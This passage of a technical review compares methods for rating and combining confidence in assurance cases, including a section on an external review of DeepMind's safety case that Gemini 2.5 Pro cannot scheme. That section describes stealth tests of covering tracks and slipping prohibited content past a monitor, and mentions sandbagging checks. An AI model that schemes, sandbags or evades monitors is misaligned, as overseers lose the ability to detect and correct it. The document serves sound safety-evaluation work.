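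Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer was paying attention. They sent him twelve probabilities to check, three of which they had falsified, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. They conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. But an expert who always notices false figures would catch all three, while one who notices half of them would catch all three one time in eight. By Good's measure, the result favours the first expert over the second by only 8 to 1, which is weak support on the forensic scale. Catching planted errors also doesn't show that the reviewer would have noticed an honest mistake that most of his profession shares.

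Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods of estimating a risk can agree and both be wrong. They hope to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks, and then compare the predictions with the results.

### A review of Google DeepMind's evidence

In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is usable knowledge of its own circumstances. It tested for both abilities and concluded that the model fell short.

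*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, and two of them assessed the test evidence. They asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and chose from five ratings: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

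| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good guide to the real ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model performs poorly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The ratings fall as the claims move from what DeepMind measured to what its safety case needed. Even the claims about performance were rated only "moderate", though a measured claim should be almost certain. This may be because they go beyond the scores. The stealth claim, for example, compares the model with humans, and DeepMind had acknowledged that its human results were few and noisy.

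Barrett's team gave the most weight to two stealth tests, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to get prohibited content past a monitor, because a stealthy model should have done better on both. A test of long-term strategic rule-breaking was less informative, since a stealthy model might fail it through bad planning.

The situational awareness tests overlapped heavily. In nine of the eleven, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a job without changing a configuration file. Suppose each test had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Eleven independent tests would have a combined ratio of 86, which is moderate support on the forensic scale. If the nine similar tests count as one, the combined ratio is 3.4, which is weak. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that a model builds up through memory or repeated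 conversations.

The reviewers did not publish likelihood ratios because they considered the estimates too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another, and thought the main dispute was whether the results would carry over to deployment. These are good reasons not to publish a precise figure such as 3.4. But the reviewers' labels have no ranges, so a reader can't tell whether "moderate" means a ratio of 3 or 30. They could have given an upper limit, which requires less precision. For example, a reviewer who thinks a model with the relevant awareness would fail this set of tests at least a quarter of the time can say that the ratio is at most 4.

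The results rated "weak confirmation" still favoured DeepMind's claim, so the label does not mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably dangerous. A reader who takes the results as a warning is making the mistake that Martire and colleagues observed. The reviewers had also set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset the developer's bias, and they were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case for a real decision or meant it as research.

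The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, so better tests alone would not have established the top claim. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment. A model with similar access might do comparable damage through a single change that its overseers accept.

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said that the exercise made them examine it from different angles, but that the ratings were "not directly useful". They recommend the exercise to other reviewers if time permits. Their reasons are more useful to a developer than their labels because the reasons show what to test next. Those tests would cover the whole deployed system, with its tools and memory, over many sessions, and would include separate checks for sandbagging.

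## Combining ratings into a verdict on the whole argument

The reviewers of DeepMind's evidence rated six claims separately, but an executive who has to approve a deployment needs a verdict on the whole argument. Someone therefore has to combine the ratings, one reasoning step at a time, from the evidence up to the top claim. The right method depends on how the parts of each step are related, even when the individual ratings are identical. If three safeguards must all work, confidence in the set is lower than confidence in any one of them, whereas three independent tests that support the same claim justify more confidence in it than any one test could.

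### Rules that use only the order of the labels

Under a weakest-link rule, the conclusion takes the label of its weakest support. This needs no numbers and prevents a developer from hiding one weak part among many strong ones, but it ignores the number of parts. If "strong" means 90% confidence and a claim depends on ten independent strong subclaims all being true, the rule labels the claim strong, although the chance that all ten are true is only 35%. The rule is too harsh when the parts are alternative arguments for the same claim, because it rates the claim moderate whether it has one independent moderate argument or twenty.

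A majority rule gives the conclusion the label that most of its supports have. It suits a panel of reviewers who have all rated the same argument, because one eccentric reviewer can't change the result. It is dangerous for combining the ratings of an argument's parts. If nine safeguards are strong and the tenth, on which they all rely, is weak, the majority label is still strong.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose a stricter form of the weakest-link rule. Each claim is true, false or uncertain, and an assessor may call it true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. That takes four things:

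- The evidence points consistently in one direction, and someone has actively looked for counter-evidence.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- Its source is trusted and has no conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified it.
- The methods are recognised and the testers applied them correctly, or independent experts have approved a new method.

By the third criterion, an AI company's tests of its own model would not be enough without an outside check.

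Hafver and colleagues apply the rule to a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs of structures. The tool did as well as human experts on a set of test images, and the knowledge behind that result is strong. But experts might find more cracks by inspecting a structure in person than by looking at pictures of it. Nobody has ruled this out, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection is uncertain, however good the test results are.

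In an argument that needs all its parts, one uncertain claim makes the top claim uncertain. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties. An assessor may still treat an unproven claim as an assumption if there are reliable means of enforcing it, or of noticing when it fails and responding. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases. The method would show an AI developer where to work next, but it would rate almost any current safety case "uncertain", and an executive couldn't tell from that verdict whether a case had one small doubt or fifty large ones.

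None of these rules lets several moderate arguments add up to a strong one. A rule that did would need more than the order of the labels. If moderate evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 and strong evidence has a ratio of 100, two independent pieces of moderate evidence are as strong as one piece of strong evidence. If strong evidence has a ratio of 1,000 instead, it takes three moderate pieces. If moderate evidence then has a ratio of only 2, it takes ten. A rule based only on the labels and their order would require the same number of pieces in all three cases, so it would be wrong in at least two of them.

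Fixed ranges narrow the possible verdicts but don't always determine a single one. On the forensic scale, moderate evidence has a ratio of 10 to 100, so two independent pieces have a combined ratio of 100 to 10,000. Their joint support is "moderately strong" or "strong", depending on where in the range each piece falls. Three such pieces have a combined ratio of at least 1,000, so they always reach "strong". An organisation can adopt a rule that two moderate ratings make a strong one, but the rule depends on assumptions about the size of the steps on its scale and the independence of the evidence.

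The same question arises for small doubts that an author leaves unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a doubt "minor" if it is harmless alone but many like it might not be. They suggest that ten minor doubts might be acceptable and a hundred might not, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Other researchers keep the words but calculate with numbers behind them. Many use Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes a 50% based on plenty of balanced evidence from a 50% based on none. The assessor divides a total of 1 into three parts:

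- Belief is the part committed to the claim being true.
- Disbelief is the part committed to the claim being false.
- Uncertainty is the part she can't commit either way.

An assessor with plenty of balanced evidence might assign 0.45 to belief, 0.45 to disbelief and 0.1 to uncertainty. With no evidence, she might assign 0, 0 and 1. Belief plus uncertainty is the claim's plausibility, which is the degree to which the evidence allows the claim to be true.

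Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. Suppose two tests each justify a belief of 0.6 in a claim and leave an uncertainty of 0.4. The assessor remains uncertain only if both tests leave her uncertain, so her uncertainty falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and her belief rises to 0.84.

Dempster's rule works less well when the sources disagree. Suppose one expert has a belief of 0.9 and another has a disbelief of 0.9, each with an uncertainty of 0.1. The rule discards the combinations in which they contradict each other and scales up the rest. The result is about 0.47 belief, 0.47 disbelief and 0.05 uncertainty, so the assessor ends up less uncertain than either expert. Ronald Yager's alternative rule counts the contradiction as uncertainty, which gives 0.09 belief, 0.09 disbelief and 0.82 uncertainty. This seems much more sensible here, but the choice of rule has changed the uncertainty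 from 0.05 to 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby take the large number of competing rules as a sign that researchers have not settled how to apply the theory.

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for argument structures review and assessment*, apply the theory so that assessors can work in words. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe the method, it uses a 24-point scale that combines a decision about a claim with the confidence behind that decision. The method then converts the assessments into belief and plausibility figures and carries these up the argument.

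A simple way to convert such a pair of words into numbers is to let confidence set how much of the total the assessor commits, and let the decision set how she splits that amount between belief and disbelief. If she commits 80% and nine-tenths of that favours the claim, her belief is 0.72, her disbelief 0.08 and her uncertainty 0.2. Twenty-four points is a lot, given Kent's reasons for cutting his chart to five. *Supporting assurance by evidence based argument services* uses the same kind of argument and mentions applications with only three ratings: accept, partially accept and reject.

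The most useful part of Cyra and Górski's method is that the assessor also has to say what kind of argument each step is:

- In an alternative argument, separate lines of reasoning support the same conclusion.
- In a complementary argument, each premise covers part of the conclusion, and there may be a gap that no premise covers.
- In a list of necessary and sufficient conditions, the conclusion holds only if every premise does.
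- In a list of sufficient conditions, the premises are enough together, but some of them may be unnecessary.

Each kind has its own formula, so the same labels can lead to different conclusions. Counter-evidence can also remain in the finished argument, where it adds to disbelief. Bloomfield and Rushby object to this because a large amount of favourable evidence could outweigh a decisive objection. They want the author to resolve every defeater, or show that it poses a negligible risk, before anyone calculates anything. Their approach is safer when the objections can be resolved, but some can't be, such as the possibility that a model is hiding its abilities. In those cases, it is more honest to report a disbelief figure than to remove the objection from the case.

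*Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) develops a refined method of this kind and then a purely qualitative alternative. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) summarizes the numerical version as having five levels of decision, from fully rejectable to fully acceptable, and five levels of confidence. The assessor states separately how much each premise supports the conclusion if it is true and how much it counts against the conclusion if it is false. This suits capability tests well, because a model's failure on a hacking test gives limited support to the claim that it can't hack, while a pass is strong evidence against that claim. The drawback is that the assessor must make many choices, nine for a step with three premises.

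The qualitative version uses qualitative capacities, which replace numbers with levels on an ordered scale, multiplication with taking the lowest level, and addition with taking the highest, so assessors don't have to decide how far apart "moderate" and "strong" are. However, the lowest or highest of several levels is always one of those levels, so moderate premises can't produce a strong conclusion, no matter how many there are. An assessor who wants evidence to accumulate has to use the numerical version and justify the numbers assigned to the strength labels.

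### Counting evidence with subjective logic

Subjective logic is a related system that can calculate belief, disbelief and uncertainty from counts of favourable and unfavourable evidence. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, the usual formulas are

belief = favourable / (favourable + unfavourable + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (favourable + unfavourable + 2)

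Eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. To get a single probability, the assessor adds a share of the uncertainty, normally half, to the belief, which gives 0.9 here.

Suppose two sources each supply eight favourable results. The table shows how the combined probability depends on what the sources are about.

| How the two sources relate | Operation | Combined probability |
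|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence for one claim | Add the counts | 0.94 |
| Overlapping evidence for one claim | Average | 0.90 |
| Evidence for two independent claims, both needed | Multiply | 0.81 |

Deciding what counts as one piece of evidence is harder than the arithmetic. In the earlier example, a reviewer who began with a 50% probability that the model is incapable should never go above 83%, because the same poor elicitation could have caused every failure. Counting each of the ten failed tasks as one favourable result would instead give a probability of 92%, and a hundred failures would raise it to 99%.

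### Letting the author write the rule

In Certus, Diemert and Weber's rating language, the author can write a separate rule for each step of the argument. An author who thinks two "medium" supports justify a "high" conclusion can say so for that step, and a reviewer can then ask why.

Their worked example is part of an assurance case for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Inspecting the source code can justify at most "high" confidence that a function behaves correctly, because they consider inspection inadequate on its own. Refuting a single objection also justifies at most "high", because ruling out one problem is weak evidence that everything works. These limits are sensible, and a general formula would not have supplied them.

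Another rule in the example is doubtful, and a reader can discover this only because the rule is written down. Two claims support the conclusion that the cruise control is safe. The first is that it behaves well within its known scope, and the second is that it has no unknown interactions with the rest of the car. If confidence in the second claim is at least "high", the conclusion takes the label of the first. The conclusion can therefore be rated "very high" when the second claim is rated only "high". If the car is unsafe whenever an unknown interaction exists, this breaks the rules of probability, because a conclusion can't be more probable than something it requires.

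The built-in averaging rule needs the same scrutiny. It combines one "certain" and one "zero" into "medium", but if the conclusion depends on both supports, the result should be "zero".

Writing rules also takes time. The newer version of Certus has nine levels, so a complete rule for two supports must cover 81 combinations, and a rule for three must cover 729. In practice, authors would use ready-made rules for most steps. Diemert and Weber estimated the effort for an argument with about 350 parts, assuming that one step in five needs its own rule. Their estimates were 13 hours for Certus, 14 for a method based on Bayesian networks and 26 for the method of Idmessaoud and colleagues.

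Diemert and Weber acknowledge that these figures depend heavily on guesses about timing. They allowed five minutes for each decision about a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a rule. The method of Idmessaoud and colleagues takes twice as long mainly because the assessor chooses two words for each piece of evidence, and Diemert and Weber allowed five minutes for each word. If choosing both words took five minutes, the total would be about 15 hours, and the three methods would hardly differ. Five minutes is also only enough to record a judgment that somebody has already made, and the reviewers of DeepMind's evidence took months to reach theirs.

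### Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend two formulas for almost every step. One multiplied the confidence figures for the subclaims, and the other added up the doubts about them. In December 2025 they withdrew that general advice, because both formulas give very low confidence in the top claim of any large argument, almost regardless of its structure. They now ask the assessor to identify how the subclaims relate and choose a formula to match.

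The table applies their formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. In the third row, 0.89 is the confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third if the first two are true.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
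| All needed, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
| All needed, each builds on the last | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 |
| All support one claim and overlap completely | Highest of the three | 0.90 |
| All support one claim independently | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |

Doubt about the conclusion ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150, although the three ratings stay the same. If "strong" means at least 90%, the conclusion is strong only in the last two rows. An assessor who reports only the ratings of the parts therefore gives readers very little information about the strength of the whole argument.

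Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average when the parts are not equally important. They give the example 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 and say it equals 0.865, but it equals 0.860. They probably swapped two numbers, since giving 0.85 the weight of 0.3 and 0.80 the weight of 0.2 produces 0.865. The error is harmless here, but a reviewer should recalculate the figures in a safety case.

#### When an average is valid

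Suppose a conclusion is true exactly when three subclaims are all true, and the subclaims' probabilities average 0.85, with the lowest at 0.80. The conclusion can't be more probable than its least probable subclaim, so the average is too high. The conclusion's probability must lie between 0.55 and 0.80. Averaging is valid only if the subclaims cover separate scenarios, exactly one of which will happen.

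Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system with two hazards. They put 60% of the risk in scenarios where only the first hazard occurs, 30% where only the second occurs, and 10% in everything else, including both at once. If their confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. They then multiply this by their confidence that the list of scenarios is complete and has no overlaps. If that is 99%, the result is 89.6%.

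The cyber case described at the start differs because its top claim needs both subclaims to be true, since a model in use may meet both conventional and novel attacks. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident about conventional attacks and 55% confident about novel ones. Her confidence in the top claim can't exceed 55%, so the average of 75% would be too high.

#### When separate lines of support multiply the doubts away

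The last row of the table gives by far the most favourable answer, so developers will be tempted to use it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the calculation with the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. If testing justifies 95% confidence and an automated analysis justifies 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Multiplying them leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence.

This assumes that the two methods fail independently, which the assessor must rate as a separate claim. If she is 90% confident in it, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get just under 90%. That is too low as a final figure, because testing alone already justified 95%. Even if the methods overlap completely, she still has the testing, so her confidence should be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying by confidence in a side condition is correct only if the step provides no support when the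 condition fails. Otherwise the product is a lower limit.

The formula can also overstate confidence, because it may count the assessor's starting confidence more than once. Suppose she was 90% confident before seeing any evidence, and either method alone would raise her to 95%. Multiplying the two 5% doubts gives 0.25% doubt, or 99.75% confidence. But each method alone raises her odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Both together raise them to about 40:1, or 97.6% confidence, which leaves 2.4% doubt, almost ten times the formula's figure. If she had started at 50%, the formula would have been nearly right. An assessor who starts with a high opinion of the system should therefore combine likelihood ratios instead of final confidence figures.

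When nobody knows how far two lines of support overlap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying different assumptions about the overlap. Two subclaims with 49% confidence each would give a combined confidence of 74% if they were independent, but the true figure could be anything from 49% to 98%. If the verdict is the same at both ends of that range, the assessor can stop. For more complicated dependence, they recommend a Bayesian network.

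### A plan to withdraw a dangerous model

Barrett and colleagues applied the two older formulas to part of the cyber case. To estimate the probabilities of the lowest claims in the argument, they proposed a Delphi panel in which language models play all the experts. They argued that outsiders find it hard to trust a developer's private judgment but could rerun the panel and read its reasoning.

A panel that gives the same answer twice may still be wrong. Language models trained on much of the same text may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have worked on different attacks. Barrett and colleagues recommend investigating the idea further, and that work should test how often a panel is right on questions with known answers.

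One step in their case concerned a promise to take the AI system out of service within a week if it becomes dangerous. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, it had three subclaims:

| Subclaim | Time allowed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel cyberattack | One day | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case | Five days | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline | One day | 56% |

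Multiplying the three figures gives 21.8%. Adding the doubts gives 52% + 19% + 44%, or 115%. Since doubt can't exceed 100%, confidence in the promise is 0. The plan may still succeed, but if nobody knows how the failures relate, they could together cover every possibility, so the figures don't guarantee any minimum chance of success.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that 21.8% is the exact answer for this step. The developer can update the safety case only after someone detects an attack, and will take the system offline only after the update shows that it is no longer safe. Each figure after the first is therefore the chance that a stage succeeds if the earlier stages have, so multiplying the three figures gives the probability that all three stages succeed.

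The probability that the plan works exactly as written is 21.8%. The system might still come offline within a week if detection took two days and the update took three, or if an outside researcher reported the attack. If all the subclaims hold, the promise is kept, but not all of them are necessary, so confidence in the promise should be somewhat higher than 21.8%.

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only for arguments that have already passed a logical review, in which every subclaim must be credible as a true statement. A 48% chance of detection would fail that review, so by their standards the developer would have to improve its monitoring before anyone did this calculation.

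The figures are still useful for deciding what to improve. Barrett and colleagues report Bloomfield and Rushby's warning that the absolute values high up in an argument mean little and are suitable only for comparisons. Adding ten percentage points to detection would raise the product from 21.8% to 26.3%, compared with 25.7% for the same gain in removal and 24.5% for updating the safety case. Detection is therefore the first priority if all three improvements take the same amount of work. Barrett and colleagues would also consider how much work each improvement takes and how likely the suspected weakness is to be real.

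### Why large arguments need near-certainty in every part

Either of the older formulas gives the 99.3% confidence that Barrett and colleagues needed in each of seven components. One adds the doubts, so 95% confidence overall allows at most 5% doubt in total, or about 0.7% per component. The other multiplies the confidences and gives almost the same answer, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each component, multiplying gives 48% confidence overall, and adding the doubts leaves 30%.

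A complete case is much larger. The six published cases that Diemert and Weber used to set the size of their model contain an average of 110 pieces of evidence. The table shows the confidence required in each part if the argument depends on every part and the parts are independent.

| Parts, all needed | For 95% overall | For 99% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 99.86% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 99.95% |
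| 100 | 99.95% | 99.99% |

Nobody can tell 99.95% from 99.5% by reading a test report, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors could justify even 99.3% for claims about the future. They note that their result depends on the structure of the argument and might improve if several different arguments supported each claim.

Independent lines of support could greatly reduce the confidence needed in each one. If each of the seven components had two independent lines, either of which would be enough, each line would need only about 91.5% confidence, because multiplying two doubts of 8.5% gives about 0.7%. Good evidence can realistically provide that much confidence. But if both lines depend on an assumption with even a 1% chance of being false, that chance alone exceeds the 0.7% doubt allowed for each component.

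## Modelling dependent evidence with Bayesian networks

An assessor who suspects that two lines of evidence share an assumption can represent that assumption as a node in a Bayesian network. Each node in this kind of diagram is an uncertain statement, and arrows run from it to the statements whose probability it directly affects. Each node also has a table giving its probability for every combination of truth values of the nodes that point to it. Software can use these tables to calculate how learning whether one statement is true should change belief in all the others.

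Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the method with software testing. Their plain argument that a program is correct has three main subclaims: the specification is right (99% confidence), the test oracle is right (92%) and the program passed its tests (97%). The specification states in writing what the program should do, and the oracle is whatever decides if a test's output is right, such as a list of expected results. Averaging the three figures gives 96%.

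An average is the wrong formula here, because the subclaims don't describe separate scenarios. Multiplying the figures gives 88%, but that assumes the subclaims are independent. Omitting a hazard from the specification would both cause a fault and hide it, because the programmers would build the wrong program and the testers, who derive the oracle from the same document, would mark its output as right. The same thing can happen if an AI developer uses one description of dangerous behaviour both to train a model's safeguards and to grade the tests of those safeguards.

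### A network with four nodes

In the network, arrows run from the specification to the program and the oracle, and from both of those to the test result. The probabilities are only for illustration, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe them as "plucked from the air".

| Specification | Probability | Program is then correct | Oracle is then correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Incorrect | 1% | 50% | 2% |

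The last node needs the probability that the program passes its tests:

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect program | 5% | 30% |

Imagine a million programs developed in this way. On these figures 14,900 of them are incorrect, and some of those still pass.

| Specification | Oracle | Incorrect programs | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
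| Correct | Correct | 9,405 | 470 |
| Correct | Bad | 495 | 149 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 100 | 5 |
| Incorrect | Bad | 4,900 | 1,470 |
| Total | | 14,900 | 2,094 |

About 14% of incorrect programs pass. The 1% of specifications that are wrong account for 70% of the incorrect programs that pass. About 958,000 correct programs also pass, so a pass raises confidence in a program from 98.5% to 99.78%.

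Suppose the assessor deletes the arrow from the specification to the oracle but keeps the overall rate of bad oracles at about 6%. Only 6.5% of incorrect programs now pass, and the doubt after a pass falls to 0.10%, less than half its previous value, without any new evidence. In the full network, 36% of incorrect programs face a bad oracle, because a flawed specification often causes both faults.

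### Requiring a testable specification

Nobody in this example has checked the oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby think it hard to check directly, so they suggest assessing whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to show whether it captures what the users need. They add a node for this. A correct specification has a 95% chance of being highly testable, and an incorrect one has a 20% chance. The probability that the oracle is correct now depends on both nodes:

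| | High testability | Low testability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct specification | 99% | 70% |
| Incorrect specification | 2% | 1% |

The next table compares the results Bloomfield and Rushby report with those that follow from their printed tables. "Testable" means that the developer tests a program only if its specification is highly testable.

| Probability | Reported, any specification | Reported, testable | Recalculated, any specification | Recalculated, testable |
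|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect program passes | 33.07% | 13.33% | 13.7% | 7.6% |
| Correct program passes | 98.53% | 99.45% | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Program is correct, after a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% | 99.79% | 99.91% |
| Program is correct, after a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% | 53.0% | 34.9% |

A reader can tell without any software that 33.07% is wrong. An incorrect program passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one, and a weighted average of the two can't exceed 30%.

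Changing the 30% to 85.7% reproduces all eight reported figures, so the software probably held a different number from the printed table. Someone may have entered 30 for a pass and 5 for a failure, and the software may have rescaled the pair to add up to 100%, making the pass 30/35, or 85.7%, but this is only a guess. The reported figures are from the December 2025 version. Bloomfield and Rushby issued a revision in March 2026, and anyone reusing the example should check the numbers there.

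The conclusion still holds after the correction. Requiring a testable specification makes an incorrect program less likely to pass, but it reduces the chance by about 45% rather than 60%. The example is hypothetical, so nobody's safety depended on it.

If Bloomfield and Rushby had reported only labels, readers would have had nothing to recalculate and could not have found the mistake. Without the testability requirement, correcting the mistake raises the likelihood ratio of a pass from 3.0 to 7.2, and both values are "weak" on the forensic scale. With the requirement, the correction raises the ratio from 7.5 to 13, which changes the label from "weak" to "moderate".

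### Testing combined with formal verification

Assessors often want to know how much a second kind of evidence adds. A British defence standard suggested supporting critical software with both statistical testing and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a Bayesian network for this combination in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, using the claim that a safety system will fail less than once in 1,000 demands.

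Littlewood and Wright's network has a node for the verification result, which depends on the program and the specification. The program's node now represents its probability of failure, which can take any value from 0 to 1. To be cautious, they assumed that any program will pass verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle will never report a failure. With these assumptions, twelve numbers describe an assessor's beliefs. They derived a formula for the doubt that remains after a successful proof and a run of tests without failures, so they could see why the doubt changed as well as by how much.

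How the assumptions depend on each other can change the remaining doubt by a factor of more than 400. In one calculation, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the program passes verification and 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is certain to be right whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle is certain to be wrong too.

#### When good news lowers confidence

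A long run of successful tests can even reduce confidence. In one example, the assessor is 99.6% confident in the claim before testing, but only 66.8% confident after 17,921 tests without a failure. She thought that if the specification was right, the program would probably fail about once in 2,500 demands. That rate is good enough for the claim, but it should have produced about seven failures in that many tests. Seeing none raises her probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. A wrong oracle makes a wrong specification more likely, which in turn makes a bad program more likely.

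An assessor's interpretation of a passed test depends on how she thinks oracles go wrong. In Bloomfield and Rushby's four-node network, a bad oracle rejects half of all correct programs, so a pass lowers the probability that the oracle is bad from 5.9% to 3.0%. Similarly, when an AI developer's misuse monitor has raised no alerts, there may have been no misuse, or the monitor may be faulty. The developer should first estimate how many alerts a working monitor would have raised.

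The effect of testing also depends on the claim. Littlewood and Wright show that successful tests can never lower confidence that a program is perfect, because in their model a perfect program is certain to pass.

#### When a second line of evidence helps

Two redundant shutdown systems are never less reliable than the better of the two alone. Littlewood and Wright began with the idea that the same might be true of arguments, but found counterexamples. The table gives the confidence in the claim for three of them.

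| Effect of combining the evidence | Before any evidence | Verification only | Testing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps considerably | 80% | 88% | 88% | 95.5% |
| Testing adds almost nothing to verification | 59.1% | 67.018% | 70.8% | 67.025% |
| Verification undermines testing | 80.0% | 96.6% | 99.96% | 96.7% |

In the helpful case, each kind of evidence alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two 12% doubts would give 1.4%, less than a third of the correct figure.

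In the middle row, almost 20,000 successful tests add very little to the assessor's confidence once the program has passed verification. A program that passes verification is almost certainly good if the specification is right, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the specification is wrong. The assessor believes that the oracle would then be wrong too, and a wrong oracle reports no failures whatever the program does.

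In the last row, adding a successful proof to successful tests raises the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. This assessor thinks that hardly any program is perfect, so a program has only about a 1% chance of passing verification against a correct specification, but it is certain to pass against a wrong one. Passing is therefore roughly a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong, so a successful proof raises her probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%.

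Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold beliefs like these. The assessor starts out virtually certain that the specification is right, for example, and the rule that any program passes against a wrong specification is deliberately harsh. They say their results do not show whether such reversals happen in practice. The examples are still a good reason to ask what else could explain a success before counting it as support.

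### Putting labels into a network

An assessor who prefers words can use labels as the possible states of a node. In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli divide confidence from 0 to 1 into five equal ranges, labelled "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". They apply this scale to the autopilot of an experimental NASA drone, which has to calculate the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The evidence includes wind-tunnel data, an expert review of the specification and a proof that the code implements it.

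The assessor enters each piece of evidence as a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, whose width shows how sure she is of the rating. For the proof, the curve peaks at 0.9 and has a variance of 0.05. It assigns a probability of about 51% to "very high", 35% to "high", 11% to "medium" and 2% to anything lower. Cutting off the curve at 1 lowers its average to 0.78, so an assessor who enters 90% has in effect entered 78%. She could avoid this by choosing a narrower curve.

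Higher up, the network uses weighted averages. Confidence that the autopilot computes the angle correctly centres on the equally weighted average of confidence in the proof and confidence in the specification. An average is again the wrong formula, because the computation needs both. A specification rated 0.1 and a proof rated 0.9 would give "medium" confidence. Denney and colleagues acknowledge that assessors will have to justify the weights, the starting probabilities and the network's structure.

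Hobbs and Lloyd's method uses one rule for evidence that a claim needs and another for evidence that merely helps. As Diemert and Weber describe it, the assessor chooses a rule for each step, then sets a weight for every support and a "leakage" figure for whatever the supports leave out.

- Noisy-OR is for alternative supports. Each weight is the support's chance of establishing the claim by itself, and leakage is the chance that the claim is true even if all the supports are false.
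- Noisy-AND is for supports that the claim needs together. Each weight is the damage done if that support is false, and leakage is the chance that the claim is false even if all the supports are true.

The usual formula for noisy-OR is

P(claim) = 1 − (1 − leakage) × (1 − weight₁) × (1 − weight₂) × …

where the weights are those of the supports that are true. With weights of 0.8 and 0.7 and leakage of 0.05, the claim has a probability of 94.3% if both supports are true, 81% if only the stronger one is, and 5% if neither is.

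In a noisy-AND model, the assessor starts from 1 minus the leakage and multiplies by (1 − weight) for each support that is false. Suppose leakage is 0.02, a vital support has a weight of 1 and a useful one has a weight of 0.5. The claim's probability is 98% if both are true, 49% if only the vital support is true, and 0 if the vital support is false. Other evidence cannot make up for losing the vital support, as it could in an average.

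The settings need checking because a simplified formula can change their meaning. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) uses a version of noisy-AND in which confidence equals the average of the weights when every support is true. If one support has a weight of 1 and a minor one has a weight of 0.1, confidence in the claim cannot exceed 55%, even if the assessor is certain of both. The low weight should mean that the minor support hardly matters, but including it almost halves confidence in the claim.

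### Networks copied from the argument

Software could build a network from an assurance case by turning each claim into a node and drawing an arrow from it to the claim it supports. Denney and colleagues suggest automating the construction, partly from the argument's structure. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the result has the complexity of a Bayesian network without its main advantage, because the argument doesn't record how the subclaims depend on one another.

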